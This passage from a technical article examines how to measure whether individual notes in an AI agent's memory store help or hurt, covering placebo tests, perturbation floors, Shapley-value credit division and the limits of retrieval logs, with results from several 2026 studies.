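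This finding calls for caution. The corruption seems fairly mild, judging by the published example, in which error codes replace a few words and the rest of the advice remains readable. The advice is also very general, telling the agent to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous, which a capable model would probably do anyway. That would explain why scrambling such notes doesn't hurt performance, but not why deleting them does.

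Some of the loss from deletion may be due to chance, since each group has only 106 to 187 tasks and results on such tasks often vary from run to run. ReasoningBank also had no average advantage in the tests by Hajimiri and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any block of text helps. The finding that these condensed notes contained little that the models needed is better supported. It remains unclear whether arbitrary text in their place helps.

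A placebo test is also of little use on tasks where the real material doesn't help. Zhao and colleagues gave an agent 100 questions that each require facts from several encyclopedia articles. It answered 62 correctly with its real records and notes, and between 63 and 65 with each of seven replacements. Presumably the model could answer these questions from what it already knew.

### How much does a meaningless change alter the result?

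Success rates can hide a lot of change, because gains and losses cancel out. If $g$ tasks out of $n$ go from failure to success and $l$ go from success to failure, then

$$\text{net effect} = \frac{g-l}{n}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{g+l}{n}.$$

In the earlier example of 200 tickets, 24 changed for the better and 12 for the worse. The net effect was 6%, but the result changed on 18% of the tickets. The larger number doesn't necessarily measure how much the agent relies on its notes.

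The trouble is that an agent's results also change for trivial reasons. A slightly different word early in a task can lead to a different search, then a different page, and eventually a different answer. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured how large this effect can be in robots whose memories are lists of numbers. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to pick out a colour it had seen, from three or five options. It made two attempts, and could use its memory of the first during the second. Between the attempts, the researchers edited the stored memories and then compared each result with that of an unedited run. They did this for 388 pairs of runs:

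| Edit to the stored memories | Share of results that changed |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0% |
| Smallest numerical change the computer can represent | 11.9% |
| Memory of a different episode with the same key fact | 13.1% |
| Memory of a different episode with a different key fact | 14.2% |

The different-fact swaps altered 14.2% of results, only about 1 point more than the same-fact swaps (90% interval −2.3 to +4.4). A change far too small to carry any information altered almost as many. The exact copies altered 0%, so without these other comparisons, a researcher might well have concluded that the robot relies on the facts it remembers.

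The 11.9% is a perturbation floor, the share of results that change after a meaningless edit. An experimenter has to compare the effect of a meaningful edit with this floor, not zero. Exact repeats can give a floor that is far too low, because a simulator with fixed random choices will reproduce the same run. In this experiment, the exact copies also skipped the routine that installs edited memories, so the routine may have caused part of the 11.9%. The number is still just as useful as a floor, because the swaps went through the same routine.

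The experiment was a poor test of whether the robot used its memory. The colour appeared again in the second attempt, so the robot didn't need to remember it. Its success rate was also close to chance (34.0% with three options and 23.5% with five), and some of the swapped memories didn't reach the robot intact. The result shows that sensitivity is weak evidence on its own, but it doesn't show that robots in general ignore what they remember.

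For contrast, Luo and colleagues built a task in which memory is essential. The robot learns which of two drawers holds an object, and later must choose between them when both are closed. A simple program makes the choice from the stored records. It was correct 53.0% of the time without memory, 51.5% with shuffled records and 100% with the right ones. Shuffled records were no better than none, so the content accounts for the whole gain. In a separate test of 401 decisions, tiny numerical changes and swaps that kept the same fact altered no decisions, while swaps that changed the fact altered all 401.

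For text notes, an edit that preserves meaning could be an extra line break or a reworded sentence. When the agent's outputs vary from run to run, rerunning it with no changes also helps by showing how much results differ by chance. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) ran a coding agent without memory four times on the same 500 tasks. On average, each run solved about 18 tasks that another run failed. With four different memory set-ups, the agent gained 17 to 20 tasks on average and lost 15 to 21, compared with runs without memory. If a developer compared one run with memory to one without and found 20 newly solved tasks, the gain would probably be ordinary variation.

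### Delivered, used and useful

A null result from a placebo test doesn't show where the process failed, so it helps to separate three possibilities. The note may not have been delivered (the text never reached the agent's context), used (the agent read it but did nothing differently) or useful (the agent followed it but the result was no better).

Xu and colleagues try to make these distinctions from the logs of completed runs. For each piece of memory the agent received, a judging model checks whether the text was relevant and new to the agent, whether the agent acted on a specific detail in it, and what happened afterwards. The judge must cite the steps that support its verdict. They applied this method to 8,000 runs with memory. The average success rate of each set-up in these runs was within 0.4 percentage points of the 73.0% without memory.

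Most of the memory made no visible difference. Depending on the set-up, between 71.5% and 98.6% of the entries in an average delivery were irrelevant, and the agent left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused. It acted on 714 entries in total. The judge rated 421 of these as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as having no effect, and could not tell for the remaining 213.

A verdict of "helpful" means only that, in the log, the agent followed an entry and then made progress. It would often have made that progress without the entry. Of the 383 runs with a result and at least one helpful entry, 260 were on tasks that the agent had solved in all four of its runs without memory. In 71 runs with memory, the agent solved a task that it had failed in all four runs without memory, but in 64 of those 71 it had not acted on any entry. The logs are useful for finding notes to test, but establishing whether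 those notes made a difference still requires an ablation or a placebo.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a note changes what an agent does without any clear benefit. A shopper asks what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. One of the agent's notes advises against opening an order's details when the total is already visible. The agent cites this advice, skips the details and reports the total for an order from October 2022. Without notes, it opens the details of a different order and reports $365.42. The researchers say the note distracted the agent, because the evaluation accepted only the answer given without notes. But another example in the same paper dates the second order to May 2023, so the accepted answer appears to be wrong, and the example doesn't establish that the note did any harm.

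Changing an agent's memory can change its behaviour without improving its choices. Zhang and colleagues tested a robot that takes a block from one of two trays and later has to return it. They constructed pairs of histories that ended in identical scenes, with both trays empty, so the robot had to rely on its memory to know where the block belonged. Swapping one memory for the other changed the robot's movement in all 64 pairs, but it chose the correct tray with both memories and under every random seed in only 20 of them. At a decision point in another task, the movement changed every time, but the robot always headed for the same tray, whichever memory it had. An altered-fact test should therefore specify in advance how the behaviour ought to change.

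Notes may change an agent's behavior in the right direction without improving the final result. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of six agents that answered questions together. Two of the agents held the relevant evidence, and in each round every agent chose whose answer to read before revising its own. The memory consisted of statistics about how helpful each peer had been on earlier questions. The study compared groups that started with their own statistics, with none, or with the same statistics shuffled among the peers.

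Agents with their own statistics chose better than agents that started from nothing. They chose another agent with evidence more often, by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma-4-31B. For Qwen, the content of the memory clearly mattered. Its choices fell short of the best available colleague by 49.4 with the correct statistics and by 53.3 with either shuffled statistics or none. A complete shuffle might have shown a larger difference, because about a third of the records for agents with evidence stayed attached to an agent with evidence.

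The final answers did not measurably improve. On a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer, scores changed by −1.3 points for Qwen (95% interval −3.2 to +0.6) and +0.2 for Gemma (−0.6 to +1.0). Choosing a better colleague helps only if the agent then receives a better answer and adopts it. Chu and colleagues found that Qwen agents with memory more often read an answer better than their own, so for Qwen at least part of the benefit seems to have been lost when the agents revised their answers.

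## What is one note worth for one task?

A test of the whole store doesn't show which notes deserve their place, and an agent's log shows which notes it followed without showing which ones it needed. To find out what note A is worth, the manager has to add and remove that note alone, one ticket at a time. Yang and colleagues did this with 60 notes and 1,157 pairs of a note and a later question. For a note $m$ and a task $t$, they measure

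$$\Delta U(m,t \mid F,p,s) = R_s(t, \text{ filler } F \text{ with } m \text{ at } p) - R_s(t, \text{ filler } F \text{ alone}).$$

Here $R_s$ is the score in a run with random seed $s$, $F$ is filler text, and $p$ is the place in the context where the note goes. Everything else is the same on both sides. Each answer is right (1) or wrong (0), so a single comparison can only be +1, 0 or −1.

The questions come from *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the records of agents working on test websites, including an online shop and a forum. They cover things a person would learn by working on those sites, such as what a certain page contains. Without the records, the best model answered only 14.1% correctly. Yang's team used the 295 questions that a program can grade. They cut the records into 1,889 notes, each covering one visit to one page. In the main experiment,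 the notes are verbatim copies of what the past agent saw, with a median length of 7,261 tokens. The reader, gpt-oss-120b, answers each question in one call and takes no actions.

The filler consists of four other page visits, from episodes that supplied none of the answer-bearing notes. Without it, the comparison run would have an empty context, and the difference between the two runs would include the effect of having anything to read. The researchers also froze the store before choosing any pairs, so the two contexts differ by exactly one item.

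### A writer that can't see the question

The writer sees only the page visit, because if it also knew the later task, it could just write down the answer. If the support agent knew, while writing note C, that the customer would later ask for the bank's trace number, it could record only that number, and the note would do perfectly on that ticket. A real agent has to guess which details will matter.

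Yang and colleagues enforce this in code. Their note-writing program accepts only a page visit as input, and they planted leaks to confirm that their checks would catch one. *S3Mem* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about long histories, follows a similar rule. Both rules allow a note that happens to contain a later answer, since notes are meant to anticipate later needs.

A comparison can also go wrong if one method gets to use the question earlier than the other. An agent can use the question to decide which notes to read, but it has to decide which notes to keep before the question exists. Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, gave simple memory systems a stream of ten facts followed by questions. A system that kept all ten facts and searched them using the question found the right one 68.7 percentage points more often than a system that kept the latest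 five and showed the latest three. When both systems kept only the latest five, the advantage fell to 15.5 points. The other 53.2 points came from access to facts that the weaker system had already discarded.

### Why most pairs show nothing

In early runs, the researchers paired notes with questions about the same websites without checking whether the notes were relevant. In about 80% of pairs, the reader failed both with the note and without it. The note's utility in such a pair is zero, but this shows only that the note wasn't enough for this reader to answer correctly. The note may have contained half of what the reader needed, or all of it in a form the reader couldn't use. These pairs also can't show whether a note did harm, because the reader already failed without it.

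To find pairs that could show an effect, the researchers built a screen that compares each note's text with the correct answer, without using the question or any model's output. A pair passes if the benchmark's scorer would accept the note's text as a correct answer, and would accept no more than eight of the roughly 900 to 1,000 notes available for that question. The limit matters because short answers, such as a single digit, appear on many pages. Without it, every one of the 1,889 notes matches at least 18 questions.

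With the limit, only 165 notes contain an answer to any question, and 119 of them answer exactly one. The experiment used 60 of the 165. It paired each with questions it answers, with matched controls (questions of the same type that it doesn't answer, according to the screen) and with random questions:

| Question paired with the note | Pairs | Right without the note | Right with the note | Wrong both times |
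|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note contains the answer | 139 | 11.5% | 46.0% | 53% |
| Matched control | 146 | 14.4% | 17.1% | 79% |
| Random | 872 | 20.5% | 26.9% | 70% |

For each note, Yang and colleagues take the average gain on the questions it answers and subtract the average gain on its matched controls. Averaged over the 60 notes, this contrast is +0.33, with a 95% interval from +0.21 to +0.46. If a note's length or clarity helps or distracts the reader equally on everything, that effect cancels out in the subtraction.

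Even in this design, the note's measured effect was exactly zero in 84.8% of all pairs. Based on the published rates, the agent failed both with and without the note in about 800 of these 981 pairs. It succeeded either way in the other 180 or so, where the note had no room to help. The 84.8% is therefore not the share of notes that are useless.

The random pairs show why counting the helpful notes would also mislead. A random note turned 11.8% of wrong answers into right ones and 14.5% of right answers into wrong ones. The similar rates suggest that inserting almost any page changes some answers, perhaps because some questions offer only a few possible answers. Since the reader started with far more wrong answers than right ones, these changes produced 82 gains and 26 losses, and so a positive average. Some of the gains reflect real content, since random notes that happened to contain the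 answer helped more often. But a manager who tested unrelated notes on hard tickets could see a small benefit simply because most of the answers were wrong to begin with.

### Is the result circular?

The screen picks notes that contain the answer, and the experiment then finds that these notes help the reader give it. Yang and colleagues accept that this is primarily a check that the method detects an expected effect. They also tested whether the effect depends on using the correct answers to choose the pairs.

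For this test, a model judged whether each note contained the specific information requested in the question, without seeing the correct answer. The pairs it picked included 32 that the original screen had never selected. The reader got 5 of these right without the note and 16 with it, while on 42 matched controls it went from 6 right to 5. The contrast is +0.37, close to the original, although the interval is wide (+0.05 to +0.70). The same model picked the pairs and served as the reader, so it may have picked pairs that it finds easy. A simpler word-matching screen showed no effect, apparently because it failed to find relevant notes.

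This addresses the worry about selection. Unsurprisingly, the notes still help because they contain the requested information, but the reader gave a wrong answer in 54% of the pairs where the note contained the right one. The reader could find text in a context of this length, since it recovered a code planted in the note in all 22 trials. Finding the line that answers a question on a cluttered page seems to be harder. These failures are also the clearest demonstration that a note can score zero even when it contains useful information.

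### What summaries leave out

The notes so far have been complete copies of pages, which are closer to a log than to notes A to D. The researchers also had a model write two shorter versions of each page, a summary averaging 323 tokens and a structured record with fields such as trigger, action, outcome and lesson. In this run, the contrast was +0.32 for full copies, but neither model-written version showed a clear benefit, with contrasts of +0.06 for summaries (−0.04 to +0.16) and −0.05 for structured records (−0.14 to +0.04).

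Length alone doesn't explain the gap. In another run, the researchers padded every context, including the one without the note, with irrelevant pages until it was as long as the one with the full copy. On the questions that the original page answers, full copies still gained 0.35, while summaries gained 0.04 and structured records 0.01. This comes close to a length-matched placebo test.

A better explanation is that the short versions usually leave out the answer. The researchers checked this by cutting the full copies down to their last few thousand or few hundred tokens and testing all versions on the same 135 pairs:

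| Version of the note | Median tokens | Answer still in the text | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 8,344 | 100% | +0.34 |
| Last 4,096 tokens | 4,096 | 84% | +0.31 |
| Last 1,024 tokens | 1,024 | 48% | +0.19 |
| Cut to the summary's length | 282 | 29% | +0.08 |
| Summary | 282 | 18% | +0.03 |
| Structured record | 216 | 13% | −0.04 |

The gain falls roughly in proportion to the share of notes that still contain the answer. Summaries gained 0.25 when they kept the answer and nothing when they lost it. The model-written summary did no better than blindly keeping the end of the page (the difference is within the margin of error). Each summary also takes about 8,000 tokens to write, so on these figures it would have to be used more than about five times to deliver more benefit per token than the full copy, and its benefit may be zero.

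This happens because the writer has to drop most of the page without seeing the later question, which may ask about any part of it. Huang found the same limit in a simpler form, where no method of searching the remaining facts could find one the system had dropped. The experiment used only one writer and one set of instructions, so it doesn't show that model-written notes are worthless. The structured format was also a poor fit for questions about facts, because it was designed to record lessons about procedures. A writer told to keep names and numbers might have done much better.

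### How far the result extends

Yang and colleagues also tried two coding benchmarks and found no measurable effect, even with raw notes. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the notes were reusable helper routines. Their average utility was −0.01 (−0.05 to +0.02), and 122 of 127 pairs didn't change. The narrow interval makes a large average benefit unlikely for this reader and these notes. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software projects, average utility was −0.05 (−0.17 to +0.07). That result comes from 40 pairs, nearly all from one project, and is compatible with a modest benefit. Because raw notes had no measurable value on either benchmark, neither can show whether summaries preserve that value.

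The positive result therefore applies to recalling facts in a single call. Note A tells the agent how to carry out a search, so its value would show up over many steps of work. The result also depends on how the researchers constructed the pairs. They chose notes that contained answers, which are under a tenth of the total, and favoured those that answered several questions. No stream of real tasks would match notes to questions this way, so the rates of help and harm don't predict how often a stored note would help in practice. The filler never contained competing evidence, which probably makes the benefit larger than it would be in a deployed system. Testing one note at a time also can't show whether two notes repeat or complete each other.

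### How stable is a single measurement?

Within one session, repeated runs agreed on all 1,157 pairs, but when the researchers sent 1,124 identical requests without a note a day later, 82 of the scores changed. Repeats made seconds apart on the same server can miss such changes entirely, so both sides of a comparison should run in the same session.

The note's position also matters. The researchers reran the answer-bearing and control pairs with the note at three randomly chosen positions among the filler pages. The label (helped, unchanged or hurt) changed with position in 28 of 284 pairs, or 10%. Only 81 pairs showed an effect at any position, and the 28 make up 35% of those. Notes that contained the answer added 0.30 in the middle of the context and 0.43 at its ends. This pattern won't hold for every model. *Mixing Matters* (2026) finds that transformers, the usual design for language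 models, favour evidence near the beginning and the end, while state-space models, which compress what they have read into a running internal state, favour the end without the same advantage at the beginning.

Changing the reader has a larger effect on the labels. With gemma-4-31B-it in place of gpt-oss-120b, the two readers gave the same label to 225 of 275 pairs. That is 82%, but chance alone would produce a lot of agreement when most pairs are zeros. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

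$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It equals 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it is 0.58. Of the 105 pairs where the note changed the score for at least one reader, both readers benefited in only 55.

The average result is more stable. The contrast between answer-bearing and control pairs was +0.50 in the session with random positions. In a session that ran both readers, it was +0.35 for the first and +0.60 for the second. The contrast was positive each time, but its size varied more than the original interval suggests, because that interval doesn't cover differences between sessions or readers. A reader can also have a larger utility because it does worse without notes, rather than because it uses them better. The second reader's average gain over all 275 pairs was 0.10 higher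 than the first's, and about 0.07 of that difference came from doing worse without the notes.

So the manager should test note A on many tickets and in several positions, even if the agent gives the same answers when asked again.

### A profile instead of a value

Many memory systems nevertheless give each note a single number. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) proposes Memory Worth, which is essentially the success rate of the episodes in which the agent retrieved the note. It is easy to compute, but it mixes the note's effect with the difficulty of the tasks. Suppose the agent retrieves note A for long order histories, where it raises the success rate from 20% to 60%, and note D for password resets, where the agent succeeds 95% of the time regardless. Memory Worth would be 0.60 for A and 0.95 for D, although A is worth 0.4 on its tickets and D is worth nothing. Simsek is clear that the number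 measures association, not causation. In simulations, its rank correlation with the notes' true usefulness was 0.89 when retrieval was random, but about −0.33 when task difficulty confounded the results. *Leto* (2026) describes a system that keeps a similar running index for each note, and likewise presents it as a rule of thumb for choosing notes, not a measurement of what each contributes.

Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging actual differences with and without the note over similar questions. But an average still hides a lot. A note that helps on one question and hurts on another can have the same average as a note that does nothing. The full profile, with one utility for each task, keeps these cases apart. It can be turned into a single value only by assuming how often each task will come up:

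$$V(m) = \sum_t w_t\, \Delta U(m,t),$$

where $w_t$ is the share of future tasks that are of type $t$. Say one ticket in 500 is a follow-up to ticket 4417, where note C raises the success rate by 0.8, and one in 50 concerns some other missing refund, where it lowers the rate by 0.1. If the agent reads the note in both cases, its value is $0.0016 - 0.0020 = -0.0004$, and the store would be better off without it. If the agent reads it only for ticket 4417, the value is +0.0016. So whether C is worth keeping depends on the mix of tickets and on how well the agent picks its notes.

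Picking the right notes is difficult. The best search method that Yang and colleagues tried placed only 40% of the notes containing a question's answer in its top ten results, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

The study was originally designed to find notes that help with one task and hurt with another, but it found no good evidence of them among the answer-bearing pairs. This is weak evidence against such notes, because the reader was right without the note in only 16 of these pairs, which left few chances to see harm. Such notes are easy to construct. For example, *COUNTERMEM* describes a correction to a database query that replaces "greater than 18" with "at least 18". The correction is right when a request includes people aged exactly 18 and wrong when a similar request excludes them.

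Experience can also go from helping to hurting when the task stays the same but the tools change. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on small services that sometimes changed without notice, for example by making 4 the highest priority instead of 1. When the documentation didn't explain what the numbers meant, agents new to the task succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with an earlier successful task in their context succeeded 100% of the time if the service was unchanged, which was 37 points higher, and 23% of the time if it had changed, which was 40 points lower.

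Those agents still had the earlier task in the conversation. In a separate test, agents wrote what they had learned to a memory file and started a new session. Outdated files lowered the success rate by 27 points compared with files written for the current version, and recording the version number in the file only reduced the loss to 20 points. A note's utility therefore still needs to be measured again after the tools change, even if the note is labeled with its version.

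## How is credit divided among notes that are read together?

An agent usually reads several notes together, and their contents can overlap. Suppose the support desk's store contains two versions of note A, written after two different tickets. On tickets with long order histories, the agent succeeds 50% of the time with neither version, 70% with either one alone, and 70% with both, because reading the same advice twice adds nothing.

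The obvious test is leave-one-out, which means removing one note and rerunning the task with the rest. Removing either version alone changes nothing, so each gets a value of zero. If the manager then deletes every zero-value note, it loses both versions and the success rate falls by 20 points. Testing each note alone among filler text, as in the single-note experiments, instead gives each version a utility of 0.2. These add up to 0.4, twice what the two versions contribute together.

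### The Shapley value

A standard way to divide the credit comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. Imagine that the notes enter the agent's context one at a time in a random order. Each note gets credit for the change in the success rate at the moment it enters, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ notes,

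$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the success rate when the agent reads exactly the notes in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which the notes in $S$, and no others, come before note $i$. Two notes have only two orders:

| Order of entry | Credit to version 1 | Credit to version 2 |
|---|---|---|
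| Version 1, then version 2 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 |
| Version 2, then version 1 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.1** | **0.1** |

The two values add up to 0.2, the real gain from having both notes. The values always add up to the real gain because, whatever order the notes are added in, the changes at each step add up to the difference in score between reading all the notes and reading none. The method also gives equal credit to interchangeable notes and no credit to a note that never changes the score.

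A fair division of credit doesn't say which notes to keep, however. Suppose two other notes work only as a pair, because one says which page shows the bank's trace numbers and the other gives the code that opens the page. Either note alone leaves the success rate at 50%, and both together raise it to 70%. Each again has a Shapley value of 0.1, but the manager can safely delete one of two duplicates and has to keep both halves of a pair. A second number separates the two cases:

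$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

The interaction is −0.2 for the duplicates and +0.2 for the pair. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates this interaction alongside the Shapley value, but uses it only to describe how notes relate, not to decide which ones to remove.

### Two notes with the same mistake

Leave-one-out misses harm for the same reason it misses benefit. Suppose two notes both give the wrong refund period, and reading one or both lowers the agent's success rate by $\Delta$. Removing either note leaves the other, so the success rate doesn't change and both notes look harmless. When notes are added in a random order, the first of the two gets the full $-\Delta$ and the second gets 0. *MeClear* proves that each note's Shapley value is therefore $-\Delta/2$, or $-\Delta/r$ if $r$ notes repeat the mistake.

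Each copy of a harmful note gets less blame as the number of copies grows, so a method with a cut-off can miss them all. MeClear treats a note as harmful if its value is below −0.05. Five copies of a mistake that lowers the success rate by 0.2 would each have a value of −0.04, so MeClear would flag none of them.

To test the method, the researchers chose 368 questions about long conversations. An agent could answer each question correctly from its retrieved notes, until the researchers planted wrong notes in its context. One question was how some dogs reacted to snow. The right answer is that the snow confused them, but the two planted notes describe them as excited or thrilled. The agent always answered correctly without the planted notes and never with either or both. The table shows how often each test ranked the planted notes as the most harmful, and how often removing the notes it flagged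 restored the right answer.

| Planted notes | Cases | Leave-one-out: found | Leave-one-out: restored | Shapley: found | Shapley: restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong note | 375 | 68.3% | 87.2% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| Two with the same mistake | 285 | 12.3% | 6.3% | 83.2% | 68.4% |

With a single wrong note, leave-one-out restored nearly as many answers as the Shapley method, which takes more computation. Its drop to 6.3% with two redundant notes is partly a product of the design, because the researchers counted a case as redundant only if either planted note alone was enough to keep the answer wrong. The result confirms the theorem but doesn't show how often real stores contain the same mistake twice. That seems likely to happen, since an agent that misunderstands a refund rule may well write down its error after several tickets. In another 85 cases, two planted notes did harm only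 in combination. The Shapley method restored 91.8% of these answers, and the published averages imply that leave-one-out restored about as many, which is expected because removing either note breaks the combination.

The formula seems to matter less than testing many combinations of notes. Another method, ContextCite, removes random subsets of the context and fits a regression to the results. It restored 81.5% of answers across all cases, compared with 82.3% for MeClear, a difference within the margin of error. The Shapley method also removed an average of 0.6 harmless notes per case. Both methods need someone or something to mark each rerun as right or wrong, which is easy with a benchmark's answer key and much harder on a live ticket.

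### What the reruns cost

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for every subset of the notes. That means 32 subsets for five notes, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty, not counting repeated runs to average out chance. Researchers therefore calculate values only for the notes relevant to one task, and usually score only a sample of the subsets.

The simplest approach is to add the notes one by one in random orders. *MeClear* uses 16 orders. With only five notes, this saves little, because 16 random orders visit about 28 of the 32 subsets on average, and running the rest would give exact values. Sampling becomes worthwhile with larger sets, but the estimates are then less precise.

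*Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) samples subsets of notes directly. Its system, DG-Mem, stores if-then rules for answering science and mathematics questions that include pictures, such as a rule to count every object before subtracting any. The model answers each training problem once with no rules, once with all the rules for that type of problem, and once with each of a random selection of subsets of those rules. Each attempt scores 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. The system calculates each rule's Shapley value from these scores and averages it over many problems. When it retrieves rules for a new problem, it ranks them by a mixture of this average and their similarity to the problem.

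DG-Mem sets the score of every subset it didn't run to zero, which can give nonzero values to rules that have no effect. Suppose the model solves a problem regardless of which of three rules it reads, so the true values are all zero. If the system runs only the empty set, the full set and the first rule alone, it scores the other five subsets as failures. The formula then gives the first rule +0.33 and the other two −0.17 each. Such errors should mostly cancel over many problems, since the random selection differs each time, but they add noise to values that are already noisy. Wang and colleagues warn that chance variation between runs can determine the sign of a rule's value. They suggest taking a majority vote over several runs, which requires more computation.

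The benefit of dividing credit among notes is small so far. With one model, Gemini 3 Flash, ranking notes by value as well as similarity raised accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.6, 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points over ranking by similarity alone. The whole system gained 2.3 to 8.1 points over the model without notes, so most of the improvement came from having the notes, not from dividing the credit.

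*MemLens* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a demonstration system that values individual sentences from a study assistant's past conversations. The system groups subsets of these notes by size and samples from each group, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of notes. With the usual budget of 20 to 100 samples per note, valuing 50 notes for one question takes roughly 1,000 to 5,000 evaluations. A small model, by default Qwen2.5-7B, writes the answers to limit the computation each evaluation needs.

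A judging model then scores each answer, and the value of a set of notes is how much the notes raise that score. The method can therefore be used for questions without a single right answer. But the Shapley formula divides the score without correcting it, so if the judging model favored answers with tables, note B would get a fair share of an inflated gain. Using a weak model to write the answers could also make notes look valuable for containing facts that the agent's stronger model can supply without them.

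An experimenter can also choose the subsets systematically. In *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026), an agent manages an investment portfolio and retrieves four notes for each decision. It drafts the decision eight times, once for every subset that contains zero, two or four of the notes. Each note is in four of the drafts, and its contribution is the average for those drafts minus the average for the other four. This approximates the Banzhaf value, which is similar to the Shapley value but gives every subset equal weight. Using eight subsets instead of all 16 halves the number of drafts and adds only about 13% to 17% to the variance from noise, but the agent still makes eight times as many model calls as an ordinary one.

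### Giving notes credit for successful episodes

Most note-keeping agents can't afford to repeat every task, so their developers turn to the retrieval log, which records the notes the agent retrieved in each episode and whether it succeeded. A common rule, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse in *RoMeRL*, gives every retrieved note the result of the whole episode:

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,(r - Q_i).$$

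Here $r$ is the episode's reward, $Q_i$ is the running value of note $i$, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the value changes. Over time, $Q_i$ settles around the average reward of the episodes in which the agent retrieved the note, so it has the same weakness as Simsek's Memory Worth. Also, if the agent always retrieves note D ("Check your work") together with note A, both end up with the same value, even if only A helps.

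More data doesn't help. If the agent has retrieved a note in $n$ independent episodes, the expected squared error of its average reward $\hat Q$, as an estimate of the note's true contribution $\theta$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q - \theta)^2\big] = (b + a)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The last term is noise, with variance $\sigma^2$ per episode, and it shrinks as episodes accumulate. The first term, which does not shrink, contains the success rate $b$ that the agent would have had without the note, and a bias $a$ that comes from the other notes read with it and the tasks for which the agent retrieves it. Subtracting a good estimate of $b$ would remove part of the gap but leave the bias.

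*RoMeRL* calls it a "memory-reward trap" when a useless or harmful note gains a high value this way, because the agent will then retrieve that note more often. Encouraging the agent to try rarely used notes can make the trap worse. In the paper's tests, doing so spread the feedback over more notes but lowered task performance, which the paper attributes to weak notes earning credit in episodes that would have succeeded anyway. The paper's own method keeps at most four notes per task, two from successes and two from failures. This limits how many notes can hold undeserved credit, but it doesn't separate one note's contribution from another's.

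*MemTrial* measured the size of the problem by calculating each note's outcome credit and its measured contribution from the same drafts. On four sets of investment data, outcome credit had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with market performance, but only −0.03 to 0.11 with measured contribution. In this design, a note's outcome credit equals the average result of all eight drafts plus half of the note's contribution. The market moves that average far more than any note does, so a note the agent retrieved before a rally gets high credit even if it contributed little.

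On two versions of one benchmark, the low correlation is weak evidence, because the notes had a detectable effect in only 2 to 4 of 56 months, about as often as chance would produce. On another benchmark, the notes had a detectable effect on about 126 of 149 days, and outcome credit still had almost no relation to that effect. Even the properly measured contributions there did not predict those of later days, so accurate credit for past contributions isn't always a reliable way to predict future ones. The paper acknowledges that markets are an extreme case. Results in games or coding depend much more on what the agent does. At the support desk, ticket difficulty would affect results as the market does here, though presumably less.

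### Why a fixed number of notes leaves every value open

It is natural to hope that a better statistical analysis could recover each note's value from the same log. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, shows that it often can't, for a reason that has nothing to do with the sample size. The simplest version uses a linear model of the success rate,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S_t} \theta_i,$$

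where $S_t$ is the set of notes the agent retrieved in episode $t$, $\theta_0$ is the baseline success rate with no notes, and $\theta_i$ is what note $i$ adds. The notes don't interact in this model, so $\theta_i$ is also the note's Shapley value.

Suppose a store has four notes, and the agent retrieves each of the six possible pairs once. Six results for five unknowns look sufficient. But every prediction is the sum of the baseline and two note values. If every note's value rises by $s$ and the baseline falls by $2s$, all six predictions stay the same. With some invented numbers, three very different situations fit a log in which the agent succeeds 70% of the time with any pair:

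| Baseline | Value of each note | Success with one note | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Episodes with one or three notes would show whether the notes are helpful, useless or harmful, because the results would differ in each case. More repetitions of the pairs would not distinguish these cases, however many were run.

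Behnam proves this in general. If every episode retrieves exactly $k$ notes, the log does not determine the value of any note, no matter how many episodes it contains or how the notes interact. The proof is short. Take any function $v$ that gives the success rate for each set of notes, and define a second one:

$$v'(S) = v(S) + s\,(|S| - k).$$

Every set in the log has $k$ notes, so the added term is zero and the two functions predict the same results. But under $v'$, each note that enters the context adds an extra $s$, regardless of which notes are already there, so every Shapley value is higher by $s$. (If the success rates lie strictly between 0 and 1, a small enough $s$ keeps them there.) Since two different sets of values produce identical logs, no method of analysis can reliably find the right one. Standard fitting methods still return a number for every note, and their output does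 not show the problem.

The log can still help rank notes. In the four-note example, all the values move up or down together, so the differences between them are well determined. The manager could identify the weakest note but could not tell whether it helps or hurts. In the linear model, a few comparable episodes with no notes at all (the whole-store ablation again) would also fix the problem, because they directly measure the baseline that the log lacks.

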